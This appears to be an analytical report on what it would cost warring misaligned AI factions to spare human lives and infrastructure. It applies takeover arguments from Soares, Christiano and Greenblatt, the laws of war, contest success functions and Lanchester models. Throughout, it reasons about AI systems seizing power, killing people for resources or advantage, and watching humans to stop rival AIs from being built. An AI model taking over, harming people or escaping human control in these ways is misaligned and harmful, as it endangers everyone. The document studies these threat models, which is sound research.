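# What it would cost an AI faction at war to spare human lives and infrastructure

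## The question and what sparing people would require

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Several misaligned systems, or groups of them, might fight one another while people live among the things they are fighting over. This possibility has had much less attention than a contest between AI and humanity. A combatant that still cared somewhat whether people survived might pass up weapons that its rivals use, or spend resources that they save, and so fight less effectively. The size of this disadvantage is disputed. No war of this kind has happened, so the existing estimates come from argument, simple models and analogies with human wars.

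### The combatants

In this report, an AI faction is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that fights for its own goals and answers to no human government. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein lists several forms it could take: one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union, corporation or government of AI systems that differ from one another. He suggests that different systems might start to act together by pooling money through cryptocurrency and deciding policy through online polls. They could then set up police forces for mutual protection, and eventually tax their members to fund them. Goldstein is writing about war between AI and humans, but none of these steps depends on who the enemy is.

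It is less obvious why they would fight, because fighting is wasteful. In the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein takes from the political scientist James Fearon, two sides dispute a pot of resources. War destroys a share *d* of the pot, and side A wins what remains with probability *p*. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both do better under any settlement that gives each more than 0.4. Such a settlement can fail for two main reasons. The sides may disagree about *p*. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.64, and the pot is too small for both. Or they may agree about *p* but not trust each other to keep a deal, especially if one is quickly growing stronger and could reopen the terms later.

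AI systems look prone to both failures, since their abilities are hard to measure and can improve in jumps. That doesn't make war between them likely. Some people who have thought about it expect AI systems to divide the spoils by agreement and leave humanity out of the negotiations. War is an assumption of the scenario, so the conclusions that depend on it will carry less weight for a reader who thinks AI systems would bargain well.

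### Where the question came from

The question grew out of an argument about why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives three reasons. The AI could burn the biosphere for energy. Even if it left the biosphere alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to capture its output. And people who have built one superintelligence can build another, so leaving them alive means leaving a possible rival. Soares confined the argument to indifferent AI, though he added that making an AI care even a tiny bit was, in his view, almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

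Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied underneath that Soares should talk in quantities. He guessed that an AI would gain roughly a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so little that even a faint preference for or against people would decide whether it did so. He still thought an AI takeover was about as likely as not to lead to billions of deaths, and put war between powerful AI systems at the top of his list of reasons. He wrote that going a couple of days faster gains a civilisation as a whole almost nothing, but can win one combatant a much larger share at the others' expense. Soares answered that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly enough to cut them short, and the two made little further progress on the point.

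Ryan Greenblatt took up the subject again in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He considers three reasons people might die: killing them helps an AI seize or keep power, the growth of a machine economy ruins their habitat, or the AI actively wants them dead, which he thinks is fairly unlikely. Greenblatt argues that a very small wish to keep people alive would usually be enough to prevent the deaths from industrial growth, but would probably do little to prevent those from the struggle for power. It would not be enough to prevent the deaths from industrial growth if several AIs were in an industrial race they could not coordinate to slow, and sparing people would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

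That second "if" is where opinion divides.

On one view the condition fails, because people would hardly matter to a machine war economy (the mines, factories, power plants and computers that supply an AI faction's forces). Machines do the work and the fighting, so nobody needs human labour, and unarmed people are no serious threat to a faction that can fight its peers. The energy stored in living things is tiny compared with what industry can collect, and keeping the planet habitable slows that industry by weeks, or perhaps months. A faction with even a slight wish to see people live could therefore spare them and give up very little.

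On the opposing view, people are hard to spare because they live next to the targets and depend on the same power lines. The attacks that would hurt a rival most, such as bringing down a grid or burning out electronics across a continent with an electromagnetic pulse (the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground), would also leave people without water, heat and medicine. A faction that renounces those attacks has fewer weapons than a rival that does not, and between near equals a small disadvantage may decide the war. With many factions, there is also a greater chance that at least one sees a use for mass death. Greenblatt gives the example of a pandemic.

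Both views assume that some faction has residual concern, meaning whatever weight a misaligned AI still gives to people surviving, for its own reasons or because someone rewards it. Greenblatt allows for both sources. An AI might have picked up such a preference in training, or others with power might reward it for sparing people. These could be aliens it meets later, or distant parties with whom it cooperates "acausally", each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do although the two can never communicate. He puts the chance of at least a small motivation at perhaps 85%, and of a large one, above one part in a thousand, at perhaps 30%. A reader who commented on the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of any caring at no more than 10 to 15%, partly because training good enough to instil real care for people would probably have prevented the takeover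 too. Both estimates are guesses, but we can ask what a faction would have to give up to act on residual concern without settling how likely that concern is.

### A ladder of commitments

"Sparing people" could mean very different commitments for a faction, listed below roughly from least to most demanding.

1. Keep scans of people's brains, and let the bodies die.
2. Keep some people alive in shelters while the world outside becomes unliveable.
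3. Keep most people alive where they now live.
4. Leave standing what they live on, such as power stations, waterworks, hospitals and the food supply.
5. Preserve the biosphere.

Greenblatt ranks three of these by cost. Preserving the Earth costs the most, followed by keeping people physically alive and then keeping them only as uploads (digitised minds), which possibly costs a thousandth as much as preserving the Earth. He thinks all three costs are tiny compared with what an AI would eventually own. His ranking omits the two middle options, which matter most in a war, but it seems reasonable to place them between keeping people physically alive and preserving the Earth.

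It is doubtful that preserving people only as uploads or stored brain-states counts as sparing them. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, but he still describes those people as dead. He also worries that an AI that cared slightly might value something rather like humans and build an improved version of that, much as conservationists might "preserve" nature while redesigning it to suit their own tastes. Such an AI could satisfy its concern completely and leave no one alive whom we would recognise.

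The second rung separates concern for humanity's survival from concern for individual people. Keeping a few thousand people alive in a bunker would prevent extinction but do nothing for the other eight billion. Greenblatt's overall guesses are that about half of all living people would die after a misaligned takeover, but that the chance of literal extinction is only about 25%. Once the bunker is stocked, a faction that cares only about the species can fight almost as freely as one with no concern for humans at all.

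Greenblatt's ranking is also based on the very long run, on the share of cosmic resources an AI gives up by growing a little more slowly. The order could change in the first week of a war. Scanning eight billion brains takes machines, energy and time when a faction can least spare them, and shelters have to be built. Leaving people where they are may only require choosing different targets. So the commitment that takes the fewest resources over a billion years might be among the more demanding ones in a crisis, unless the faction made its scans beforehand. Each rung also doesn't automatically include the ones below it. For example, a faction that valued forests but not people could preserve the biosphere while cutting power to every city on Earth.

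### Restraint and protection

A faction can spare people through restraint or protection. Restraint means not carrying out attacks or projects that would kill people or destroy what they need to survive, which limits what the faction can do to its enemies. Protection means using resources to keep people alive despite harm done by others. It usually takes more from the faction's forces than restraint does, and how much it takes depends on what everyone else is doing.

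Industrial growth shows the difference between not killing people and keeping them alive. Even if one faction has no wish to cover the planet with factories, Greenblatt points out that any rival that does will go ahead unless the AIs coordinate or some of them actively fight the builders. People would then die even though the restrained faction had killed nobody. Without coordination, that faction could save them only by going to war to stop the expansion or by winning the war it was already in.

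Some motives proposed for AI would lead it to avoid harming people, but not to protect them. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings, including humans. Such an AI would have no particular wish for humans to exist, but it would avoid harming those who already do. Respect for boundaries would give it a good reason not to bomb a city, but a much weaker reason to station air defences around one.

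A faction that spares people may also want to watch them, because they might build new AI systems or help a rival. Soares thought killing them would be much easier than building surveillance that clever opponents could not subvert. Carl Shulman, another participant in the thread, replied that even several superintelligent police for every human would use little compared with the food and energy needed to keep that human alive, and far less than a trillionth of an advanced AI society's resources. His reply is persuasive for a society that has already won, but during a war, assigning police to watch people would leave fewer forces for the front.

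### Prohibitions and prices

A faction could forbid killing people and refuse any attack that would kill them, whatever the attack would achieve. It could instead weigh the deaths against the attack's benefits and refuse only when the benefits are too small.

The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85% also gave an example of an AI that cares somewhat about people. It loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains a thousand units from each star it can use as it likes. Killing all eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would leave them the solar system. In a war, however, the AI also has to consider its chance of winning. If the winner takes a billion billion stars (my round number, not the commenter's), eight million stars are about eight trillionths of the prize. An AI that values outcomes in proportion to the number of stars would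 refuse to spare humanity if doing so lowered its chance of winning by more than that. It would therefore spare people in peacetime but not in a close war.

The laws that govern human wars also prohibit some harms outright and require others to be weighed against military advantage. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, under which each side must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian property from military objectives, and may direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances of the moment, offers a definite military advantage. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians as such. Its rule of proportionality also bans attacks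 on legitimate targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 requires commanders to verify the target, take feasible steps to limit the harm, and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians.

The rule of distinction prohibits attacks directed at civilians, and no military necessity can excuse one, as Mark Lattimer stresses in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). Killing a commander's family to make him surrender is unlawful however many lives the surrender would save. Under the rule of proportionality, a large enough military advantage can justify incidental civilian deaths that a smaller one could not. The treaty doesn't specify how many deaths a given advantage can justify. It leaves "excessive" to judgement, and courts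 and manuals commonly use the standard of what a reasonable commander would have decided.

This body of law arose between states that all had civilians to lose, and Goldstein doubts that its distinctions would apply to combatants that have none. We use its categories here without assuming that an AI faction would obey it.

### One power station

A single power station could supply both a rival's data centre and a city of a million people. Sharing of this kind is ordinary. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that American military networks already run on the same commercial computing infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, and that the Iranian strikes were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres. Just Security's legal analysis of the strikes notes that people in the United Arab Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery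 services.

The principle of distinction does not protect the power station. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* treats almost the same case: a plant that supplies a command post is a military objective even if civilians use most of its output by far. The law has no intermediate category for objects with two uses. A faction could therefore obey an absolute ban on attacking civilians, bomb the station, and leave the city without power. Ukraine is an example of what can follow. According to Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series*, roughly half of Kyiv's 12,000 apartment buildings lost their heating at one point last winter. A prohibition therefore has to specify whether it covers only the *aim* of an attack or also its foreseeable results. A ban on aiming at people would restrict a faction very little, since people are seldom the target that matters,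 but a ban on any attack that would foreseeably kill them could rule out much of the war.

The law does limit the attacker in other ways. The attacker must judge this station individually and cannot declare the whole electricity sector a target. It must also count foreseeable knock-on harm, such as failed water treatment and interrupted hospital care. If the station is nuclear, Article 56 gives it stronger protection, with narrow exceptions. Lawyers disagree about some other limits. Israel has taken the view that military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective, so damage to its civilian offices does not count in the proportionality calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross does not accept this. For an AI faction, the equivalent question is whether the city's electricity has value in itself, as on the fourth rung of the ladder, or matters only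 because losing it would cause deaths.

If the data centre directed no weapons but earned the money that buys them, the United States would count it as a legitimate target because it sustains the enemy's war effort. Most states and commentators reject that reading of the law, because almost any productive activity would then qualify. In a machine war economy, where nearly everything supplies the war effort, the American reading would protect very little from attack.

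Suppose the blackout would kill a thousand people, and the attacker's concern for humans just meets Greenblatt's threshold for "large", meaning it would give up a thousandth of the prize, or a tenth of a percentage point in its chance of winning, to save all eight billion. If it values each life equally, it would accept a thousand deaths to raise its chance of winning by more than one in eight billion. Destroying one data centre out of a hundred thousand would surely help by more than that, so the faction would bomb the station, and the same calculation would lead it to bomb the next one. This result assumes that each death counts the same no matter how many people are left or who causes it. A faction that placed the most value on the last million people alive, or that was reluctant to kill, as many humans are, would behave differently. But caring about humans a fair amount is not enough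 to protect a particular city.

Even a faint concern for people could still matter through something like the Article 57 rule on choosing between similar targets. If the attacker can cut the line that serves the data centre, or hit the building itself, and lose almost no military effect compared with attacking the city's power supply, a very small preference for keeping people alive is enough to make it leave the city's power on. The military effect it loses by switching targets is the substitution cost. Unless that cost is close to zero, the faction would have to care far more about people than Christiano and Greenblatt had in mind for peacetime.

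Whether a faction may bomb a power station depends on what it has committed to preserve. It may if it has committed only to preserving brain scans or keeping people in a stocked shelter. If it has committed to keeping most people alive where they live, it can probably bomb one station but not a thousand. A commitment to leave infrastructure standing rules out even one. Concern for the biosphere alone gives it no reason to hold back unless the station has a reactor. These commitments only require restraint, so if a third faction bombs the station, the faction that held back doesn't have to do anything more. If it had committed to protection, it would have to take generators and repair crews from its own war, along with air defences to put around the next station.

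## How a cost becomes a military handicap

Restraint and protection can both weaken a faction. Its handicap is the fraction of fighting strength it loses through them, compared with an otherwise equal rival. The same cost can produce different handicaps, depending on what the faction is short of. A faction that is short of chips but has land to spare loses almost no strength by leaving farmland alone, whereas one that is short of land loses some with every field it spares. How much a handicap matters depends on how close the rivals are in strength and how much an advantage in strength improves the chance of winning. A 1% loss of strength may make no noticeable difference to the result, or it may decide the war.

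### The contest success function

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modelled lobbying as a contest in which rivals spend money to win a government favour. The bigger spender has a better chance but no certainty. A formula that turns spending into chances in this way is a contest success function. Another economist, Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that such formulas apply equally to wars, strikes and lawsuits. If two sides commit resources C1 and C2, Tullock's version sets the ratio of their chances at

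p1 / p2 = (C1 / C2)^m

*The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls the exponent *m* "decisiveness". When *m* is close to zero, strength hardly matters and the outcome is almost entirely chance. At *m* = 1, a side with twice the resources is twice as likely to win as its opponent, and at *m* = 10 it is 1,024 times as likely.

Suppose a faction fights a rival that would be its equal if it did not spare people. Set the rival's strength at 1 and the faction's at 1 − *h*, where *h* is the handicap. The faction's chance of winning is then

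p = (1 − h)^m / ((1 − h)^m + 1)

With a 1% handicap, the faction's chance of winning is 49.75% at *m* = 1 and 47.5% at *m* = 10. With a 10% handicap, it is 47.4% and 25.9%. A small handicap lowers the chance of winning by about *mh*/4 for a faction nearly equal to its rival. A 1% handicap therefore lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point at *m* = 1 and two and a half points at *m* = 10.

With more than two factions, each one's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power *m*, divided by the sum of all the factions' strengths raised to the same power. Ten equal factions have a 10% chance each. If one of them takes on a 10% handicap at *m* = 10, its chance drops to 3.7%, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Against a single equal rival, it would lose about half its chance. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) explains that this formula assumes third parties don't affect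 how any two factions fare against each other. The formula therefore leaves out alliances, which could easily matter more than a 10% handicap.

Jia and Skaperdas also review formulas that include a defender's advantage or the possibility of a draw. At *m* = 1, a defender's advantage that improves a faction's odds by a ninth cancels a 10% handicap. At *m* = 10, the advantage would have to nearly triple its odds. The possibility of a draw helps only a little. In one of the formulas, equal rivals can each win a third of the time and draw the remaining third. A small handicap then lowers the chance of winning by about eight-ninths as much as it would if draws were impossible.

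Hirshleifer's own proposal was that the chance of winning might depend on the difference between the two forces, and not on their ratio:

p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

The difference version uses a constant *k* in place of *m*, and the same percentage handicap becomes more serious as the forces grow. With *k* at 0.04, one of the values he plots, 99 units have a 49% chance against 100, but 9,900 units have less than a 2% chance against 10,000. I would not rely much on the second figure, because he does not show that *k* would stay the same for armies of such different sizes. He thought the ratio version suited nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective, while the difference version suited wars in which the losers have refuges, information is poor and the victors get tired. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, a doctoral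 dissertation (Hwang 2009), fitted both versions to battles in seventeenth-century Europe and tentatively favoured the ratio version, which I use below.

### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer writing during the First World War, left chance out altogether. In his model of aimed fire, every unit destroys enemy units at a fixed rate, so an army's losses at any moment are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Call the numbers of units in the two armies R and G, and let *r* and *g* be the number of enemies that one unit of each destroys per unit of time. Then

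dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, R can never reach zero, so G must lose. An army's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the *square* of their number.

If an army of 1,000 units fights one of 990 units of equal quality, the difference between the squares of their sizes starts at 19,900 and stays there. When the larger army has fallen to 500, the smaller has 480, and when the larger is down to 200, the smaller has 142. When the smaller army is gone, the larger has 141 units left, which is the square root of 19,900 and about 14% of its original force. The side that starts 1% smaller loses every time. A side that started 0.1% smaller would also lose, but the winner would keep only 4.5% of its force. There is no winner only when the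 two sides are exactly equal in strength. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that the two armies then dwindle together towards nothing.

A small disadvantage leads to total defeat in this model because it compounds. The smaller army inflicts fewer losses, so it becomes more heavily outnumbered and loses a growing share of its remaining units. In the example, the gap grows from 10 units to 141 while the two armies together shrink from 1,990 units to 141. The model leaves out retreat, reinforcements and luck, any of which could interrupt this process. If the armies had stopped fighting at half strength, with 500 units against 480, few people would call the result a defeat.

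The smaller side would be certain to lose even without the squaring. In Lanchester's second model, for artillery firing blindly into an area, strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square, and 990 units still lose to 1,000, leaving the winner with just 10. Defeat is certain in both models because they leave out chance and assume a fight to the finish.

If the square law holds, protection weakens a faction more than restraint does, even when each takes the same percentage. Restraint, such as renouncing a weapon, lowers the effectiveness of the faction's units, while protection, such as sending units away to guard a city, lowers their number. A faction needs about 5% more units to make up for giving up 10% of its effectiveness, but after giving up 10% of its units, it needs the rest to be about 23% more effective.

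The outcome also depends on whether a faction can fight with all its forces at once. In MacKay's example, an army outnumbered two to one loses even though its units are three times as effective. If it can split the enemy in half and fight the halves one after the other, it wins with nearly 60% of its force intact. The same tactic easily overcomes a 1% handicap. If 990 units fight the enemy's 1,000 in two batches of 500, they win with about 693 left. A faction slightly below parity therefore has good reason to avoid the pitched battle that Lanchester described, if its rival lets it.

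### Delay and growth

Before they fought, and perhaps while they fought, factions would be building factories and power plants. If sparing people sets a faction back by a time *d*, and economies double in a time *T*, the faction's economy is

2^(−d/T)

times the size of a rival's that started level and lost no time. A month's delay costs 5.6% if economies double every year, and half if they double every month. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, as human ones might, a month costs a quarter of one percent. So a delay that people would barely notice could halve the strength of a faction in a fast industrial race. How long sparing people would hold a faction up is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

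If fighting strength is proportional to the size of the economy, we can put the delay into the contest success function:

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(md/T))

The handicap from a delay depends on the decisiveness of the conflict, *m*, multiplied by the length of the delay in economic doubling times. At *m* = 10, a month's delay lowers an otherwise equal faction's chance of winning from 50% to 36% if economies double yearly, and to about 0.1% if they double monthly.

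This applies to a one-time delay, such as the time taken to build shelters. A continuing expense is different, because whatever a faction spends on people each month can't go into new factories. If this makes it grow 1% more slowly than its rival, it will be nearly 7% smaller by the time the rival has doubled ten times, a thousandfold expansion, and the gap will keep widening.

The formula also assumes that growth continues. When factions run out of ore, land or sunlight, a latecomer can catch up unless its rivals have already taken what was left, so the head start of a couple of days that Christiano describes could matter.

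### Leads and uncertain estimates

A faction with twice its rival's strength can usually still win with a small handicap. Under Lanchester's square law, 2,000 units beat 1,000 and 1,732 survive. If the larger faction first gives up 10% of its units to spare people, it still wins, with 1,497 left. It would lose its advantage only if it gave up half.

In the contest success function, how much a lead protects a faction from a handicap depends on decisiveness, *m*. At *m* = 1, a 10% handicap lowers the chance of winning from 66.7% to 64.3% for a faction with a two-to-one lead, a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a faction equal to its opponent. At *m* = 10, the leader's chance falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%, while the equal faction loses 24 points. High decisiveness therefore makes a handicap dangerous near parity and almost harmless to a faction that is far ahead, or so far behind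 that it would lose anyway. But a lead may not last. If economies double every month, a two-to-one lead is a one-month head start, and a one-month delay erases it.

Lanchester's law is least reliable when the armies are nearly equal, because it leaves out luck. Hirshleifer treated the law as the contest success function with *m* raised to infinity. Hwang thinks this can mislead, because the equations approximate a random process well only when the armies are large and unevenly matched. Suppose each successive loss falls on one side or the other at random, with chances proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. By my rough calculation, an army 1% smaller than its opponent then wins about 45% of the time when the larger army has 100 units, about 11% when it has 10,000, and practically never when it has a million.

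Very large machine armies would average out the luck of individual shots, but not an error that affects a whole force at once, such as a flaw in its software or a wrong guess about the enemy's weapons. A faction would therefore have to rely on an estimate of each side's power when deciding whether it could spare people and still win. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls measuring the power of states "fraught with methodological difficulty" because power has so many dimensions. Measuring the power of AI systems may be no easier.

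We can roughly estimate how much this softens the law. Suppose a faction believes that it would be exactly level with its rival if it did not spare people, but the error in its estimate of their relative numbers has a standard deviation of 10%. Even if Lanchester's law decides the battle with no luck involved, the faction would beforehand put its chance of winning at 46% with a 1% handicap and about 15% with a 10% handicap. With a standard deviation of 20%, the chances are 48% and 30%. These are close to what the contest success function gives at *m* = 16 and *m* = 8. This is to be expected, because Jia and Skaperdas show how to derive the function by multiplying each side's strength by a random factor, with a higher *m* meaning less noise.

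States have often misjudged their relative strength. Using a database they compiled, Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third since 1945. States choose the wars they start, so we would expect a better record if they could measure relative strength well, although some may have attacked out of desperation.

### How decisive real wars are

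Hwang estimated *m* from battle data, finding a value of 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 engagements of the Second World War. A 10% handicap would give a side otherwise equal in strength a 48% chance of winning at the first value and 41% at the second. Hwang measured strength differently in the two cases, so the figures don't establish a trend towards more decisive warfare that machines would continue. He had only the number of soldiers for the older battles, but for the Second World War he had ratios of combat power, a broader measure. Troop numbers miss much of what made a seventeenth-century army strong, and poor measurement makes strength look less decisive than it was.

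The wartime figure comes from a family of battle datasets that military historians coded knowing who had won. Jia and Skaperdas warn that hindsight may have coloured the historians' judgements, though they cite evidence that the bias is not severe. They also describe an analysis of these data by Rotte and Schmidt, which found that troop numbers have remained crucial in battle since 1600. Yet in that analysis, raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one whole unit added only about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, while superior leadership added 45. The effect of a 1% difference in numbers would be negligible by comparison.

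The evidence for Lanchester's law is mixed. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that analysts still use it, including for the war in Ukraine. The best case is Iwo Jima, a small island where American forces attacked a Japanese garrison in 1945. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in troop numbers there, but a linear law accounts for 90%, so the battle does not sharply distinguish between the two. The basic laws fail for the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary enormously from one battle to another, and concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, goes further. In a discussion of Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power*, it writes that nobody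 has found empirical support that validates Lanchester's theory.

Small advantages in battle can accumulate over a war, though. At *m* = 3.42, a faction with a 1% handicap wins 49.1% of battles against an equal. If the war goes to whoever wins most of 101 independent battles, the faction has a 43% chance of winning it, or less than 4% with a 10% handicap. But real battles are not independent. A side that loses one may retreat, change its methods or find an ally, and a lucky early win can decide the war. So we can't assume that the value of *m* for battles also applies to a whole war, where it could be higher or lower.

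Studies of whole conflicts disagree about how well strength predicts the winner. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard measure of relative military capability is barely better than random guessing at predicting how disputes between states turn out. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports similar results for material resources and victory in battle. But Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that states with greater military capabilities are more likely to win their wars. The results may differ partly because the disputes include confrontations that never became wars, and probably also because of how strength is measured. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes far better than the standard measure. Strength may well matter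 more than the older figures suggest, but in ways that a simple count of military resources doesn't show.

For a war between AI systems, *m* is unknown. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes it as a "technology parameter", high for conventional war and low for guerrilla war, and it is hard to say which a war between machines would resemble more. Large numbers of identical machines, with no morale to break and good information about each other, would come closer to Lanchester's conditions than any human army has. But a war fought by hacking might be decided by one undiscovered flaw, regardless of which side had more factories, and a beaten faction could survive for years in hidden data centres.

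Even at the lowest of these estimates, a faction evenly matched with its rival could accept only a small handicap to spare people. A faction that just meets Greenblatt's threshold for large concern would give up a tenth of a percentage point of its chance of winning. The largest handicap it could accept is then about 0.6% at *m* = 0.70, 0.12% at 3.42, and 0.04% at 10. These limits assume that accepting the handicap would keep people alive. If a rival would kill them anyway after winning, the faction has less reason to accept even that much.

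## The argument that sparing people costs almost nothing

Even a handicap of a few hundredths of a percent would be more than enough to spare eight billion people if people hardly mattered to a machine war economy. The view that they hardly matter has three premises: people use few resources, killing them gains little, and they pose little threat. These premises are strong for a civilisation that has finished fighting, but much weaker in the first years of a war between near equals.

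### What people use

A person burns about 100 watts of food energy, so all of humanity uses roughly 0.8 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) this way. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 TW, and the sunlight Earth absorbs at about 121,000 TW. Human metabolism equals 4% of present energy use, but only about one part in 150,000 of the absorbed sunlight. Keeping everyone at today's average standard of living, cars and factories included, would take one part in 6,000 of that sunlight.

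An AI that could collect energy beyond the Earth would give up only a tiny share of it by sparing the planet. The sun puts out more than two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, so an AI that collected all of it except the light falling on the Earth would give up a little under half a billionth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives rough estimates that imply a similar figure: solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times, and solar power elsewhere in the solar system could raise it a billionfold again. Christiano's guess that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources is therefore reasonable even for an AI confined to one star. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on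 causes they barely care about.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would mainly delay industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought that people who expect AI to improve extremely fast should estimate hours or days. Greenblatt calculates that the delay would lose well under a billionth of long-run resources. That is plausible because the stars an AI could reach will burn for billions of years, and a month is one 120-billionth of ten billion years. Neither he nor Christiano derives the one-month figure, which must depend on how soon industry could move off the Earth.

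A small share can still be a large amount. If an AI could reach several billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be several galaxies. An AI that valued every galaxy equally, and humanity at less than one galaxy, would take those galaxies rather than spare humanity. The argument works for an AI that is willing to give up a small fraction of whatever it has, as many people are when they give to charity.

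### What killing them would yield

Burning all living matter for energy, as Soares suggests an AI might do, would release something like 20,000 exajoules. That is about thirty years of energy use at the present rate, and the Earth absorbs as much from the sun in two days. Nearly all of this energy is in plants, and the bodies of eight billion people would meet the world's present energy needs for only two or three days. An early faction short of fuel would do better to mine coal, since Nachtrieb and Smith list coal resources of 578,000 exajoules.

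Killing people could also free the land they use or deprive a rival of their work. Both gains could be substantial at some stage of a war, and the last two parts of this section deal with them.

### What guarding them would take

On today's hardware, several superintelligent police per person would use a lot of resources compared with the person's own food and energy, contrary to Carl Shulman's reply to Soares. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, a technical study of how fast an automated economy could grow, adopts an estimate that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations a second. The study's typical server does thirty times that on about 12 kilowatts. One guard's mind would therefore use 400 watts, four times what the watched person's body uses, and a robot body would use about another kilowatt. One guard for each of eight billion people would use 11 terawatts, more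 than half of the current world energy supply. The servers and their buildings alone would cost about $113 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and a superintelligent guard would presumably need more computing power than a human-level one.

Shulman's claim is much more likely to hold in the advanced AI society he was describing. Better chips could greatly reduce the guards' power use. Even without better chips, the same guards would use less than 1% of an energy supply sixty times today's.

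A faction at war wouldn't need a guard for everyone, though. One guard for every thousand people would use about 0.06% of present energy. Few people know how to build an advanced AI, and none of them can do it without chips, electricity and a data centre, so the faction could guard those and ignore almost everybody. Destroying the chip plants and data centres would take the fewest resources. This could leave people alive but would destroy infrastructure they depend on, because banks and hospitals use the same computers.

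Whether people are dangerous also depends on how strong the factions are. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. He found it more plausible that a weak AI would kill most people to win a conflict. Greenblatt thinks an AI without total dominance might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people. But he also thinks killing fewer could plausibly help, for instance because the AI would keep human allies during a transition.

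Human allies could matter in a war between AI factions even if they added little strength. Suppose the soldiers, engineers and saboteurs humanity could still provide were worth 1% of one faction's strength. At *m* = 10, they would raise the chances of whichever side they joined by two and a half percentage points. People would have an obvious reason to join the side that was trying not to kill them, so sparing them could bring a faction more strength than it used up. This advantage would disappear once machines outclassed people so completely that human help was worthless, but by then guarding people would also take few resources.

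### A month's delay in wartime

Christiano did not apply his one-billionth figure to a faction at war. Such a faction might need people's property, or a lead of even a few days, to beat an equally strong rival.

If economies double every year, the 5.6% handicap from a month's delay lowers a faction's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival by about one percentage point at *m* = 0.70, five points at 3.42 and fourteen points at 10. A faction willing to give up only a tenth of a point, Greenblatt's threshold for large concern, could accept a delay of about three days at *m* = 0.70, fifteen hours at 3.42 and five hours at 10, so a month would be at least ten times too long.

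Faster growth need not increase this loss, because the delay would probably shrink as industry sped up. If economies doubled every month and sparing people took two and a half days, the faction would still be 5.6% weaker. Christiano says that believers in very rapid progress should expect a delay of hours or days. Because growth would also be faster, that shorter delay gives them no special reason to think people would be safe in a war.

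Greenblatt also makes exceptions in his notes. One, for uncoordinated industrial races, is close to Christiano's. Another is for an AI so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it wants from a month's delay. War would make any faction impatient in this sense, even one whose goals could otherwise wait, because a 5.6% loss of strength is 56,000 times a millionth. A third is that an AI might never get round to keeping people alive, as human organisations often neglect small tasks unrelated to their main work, even when those tasks take few resources. A faction fighting for its existence seems especially likely to do this.

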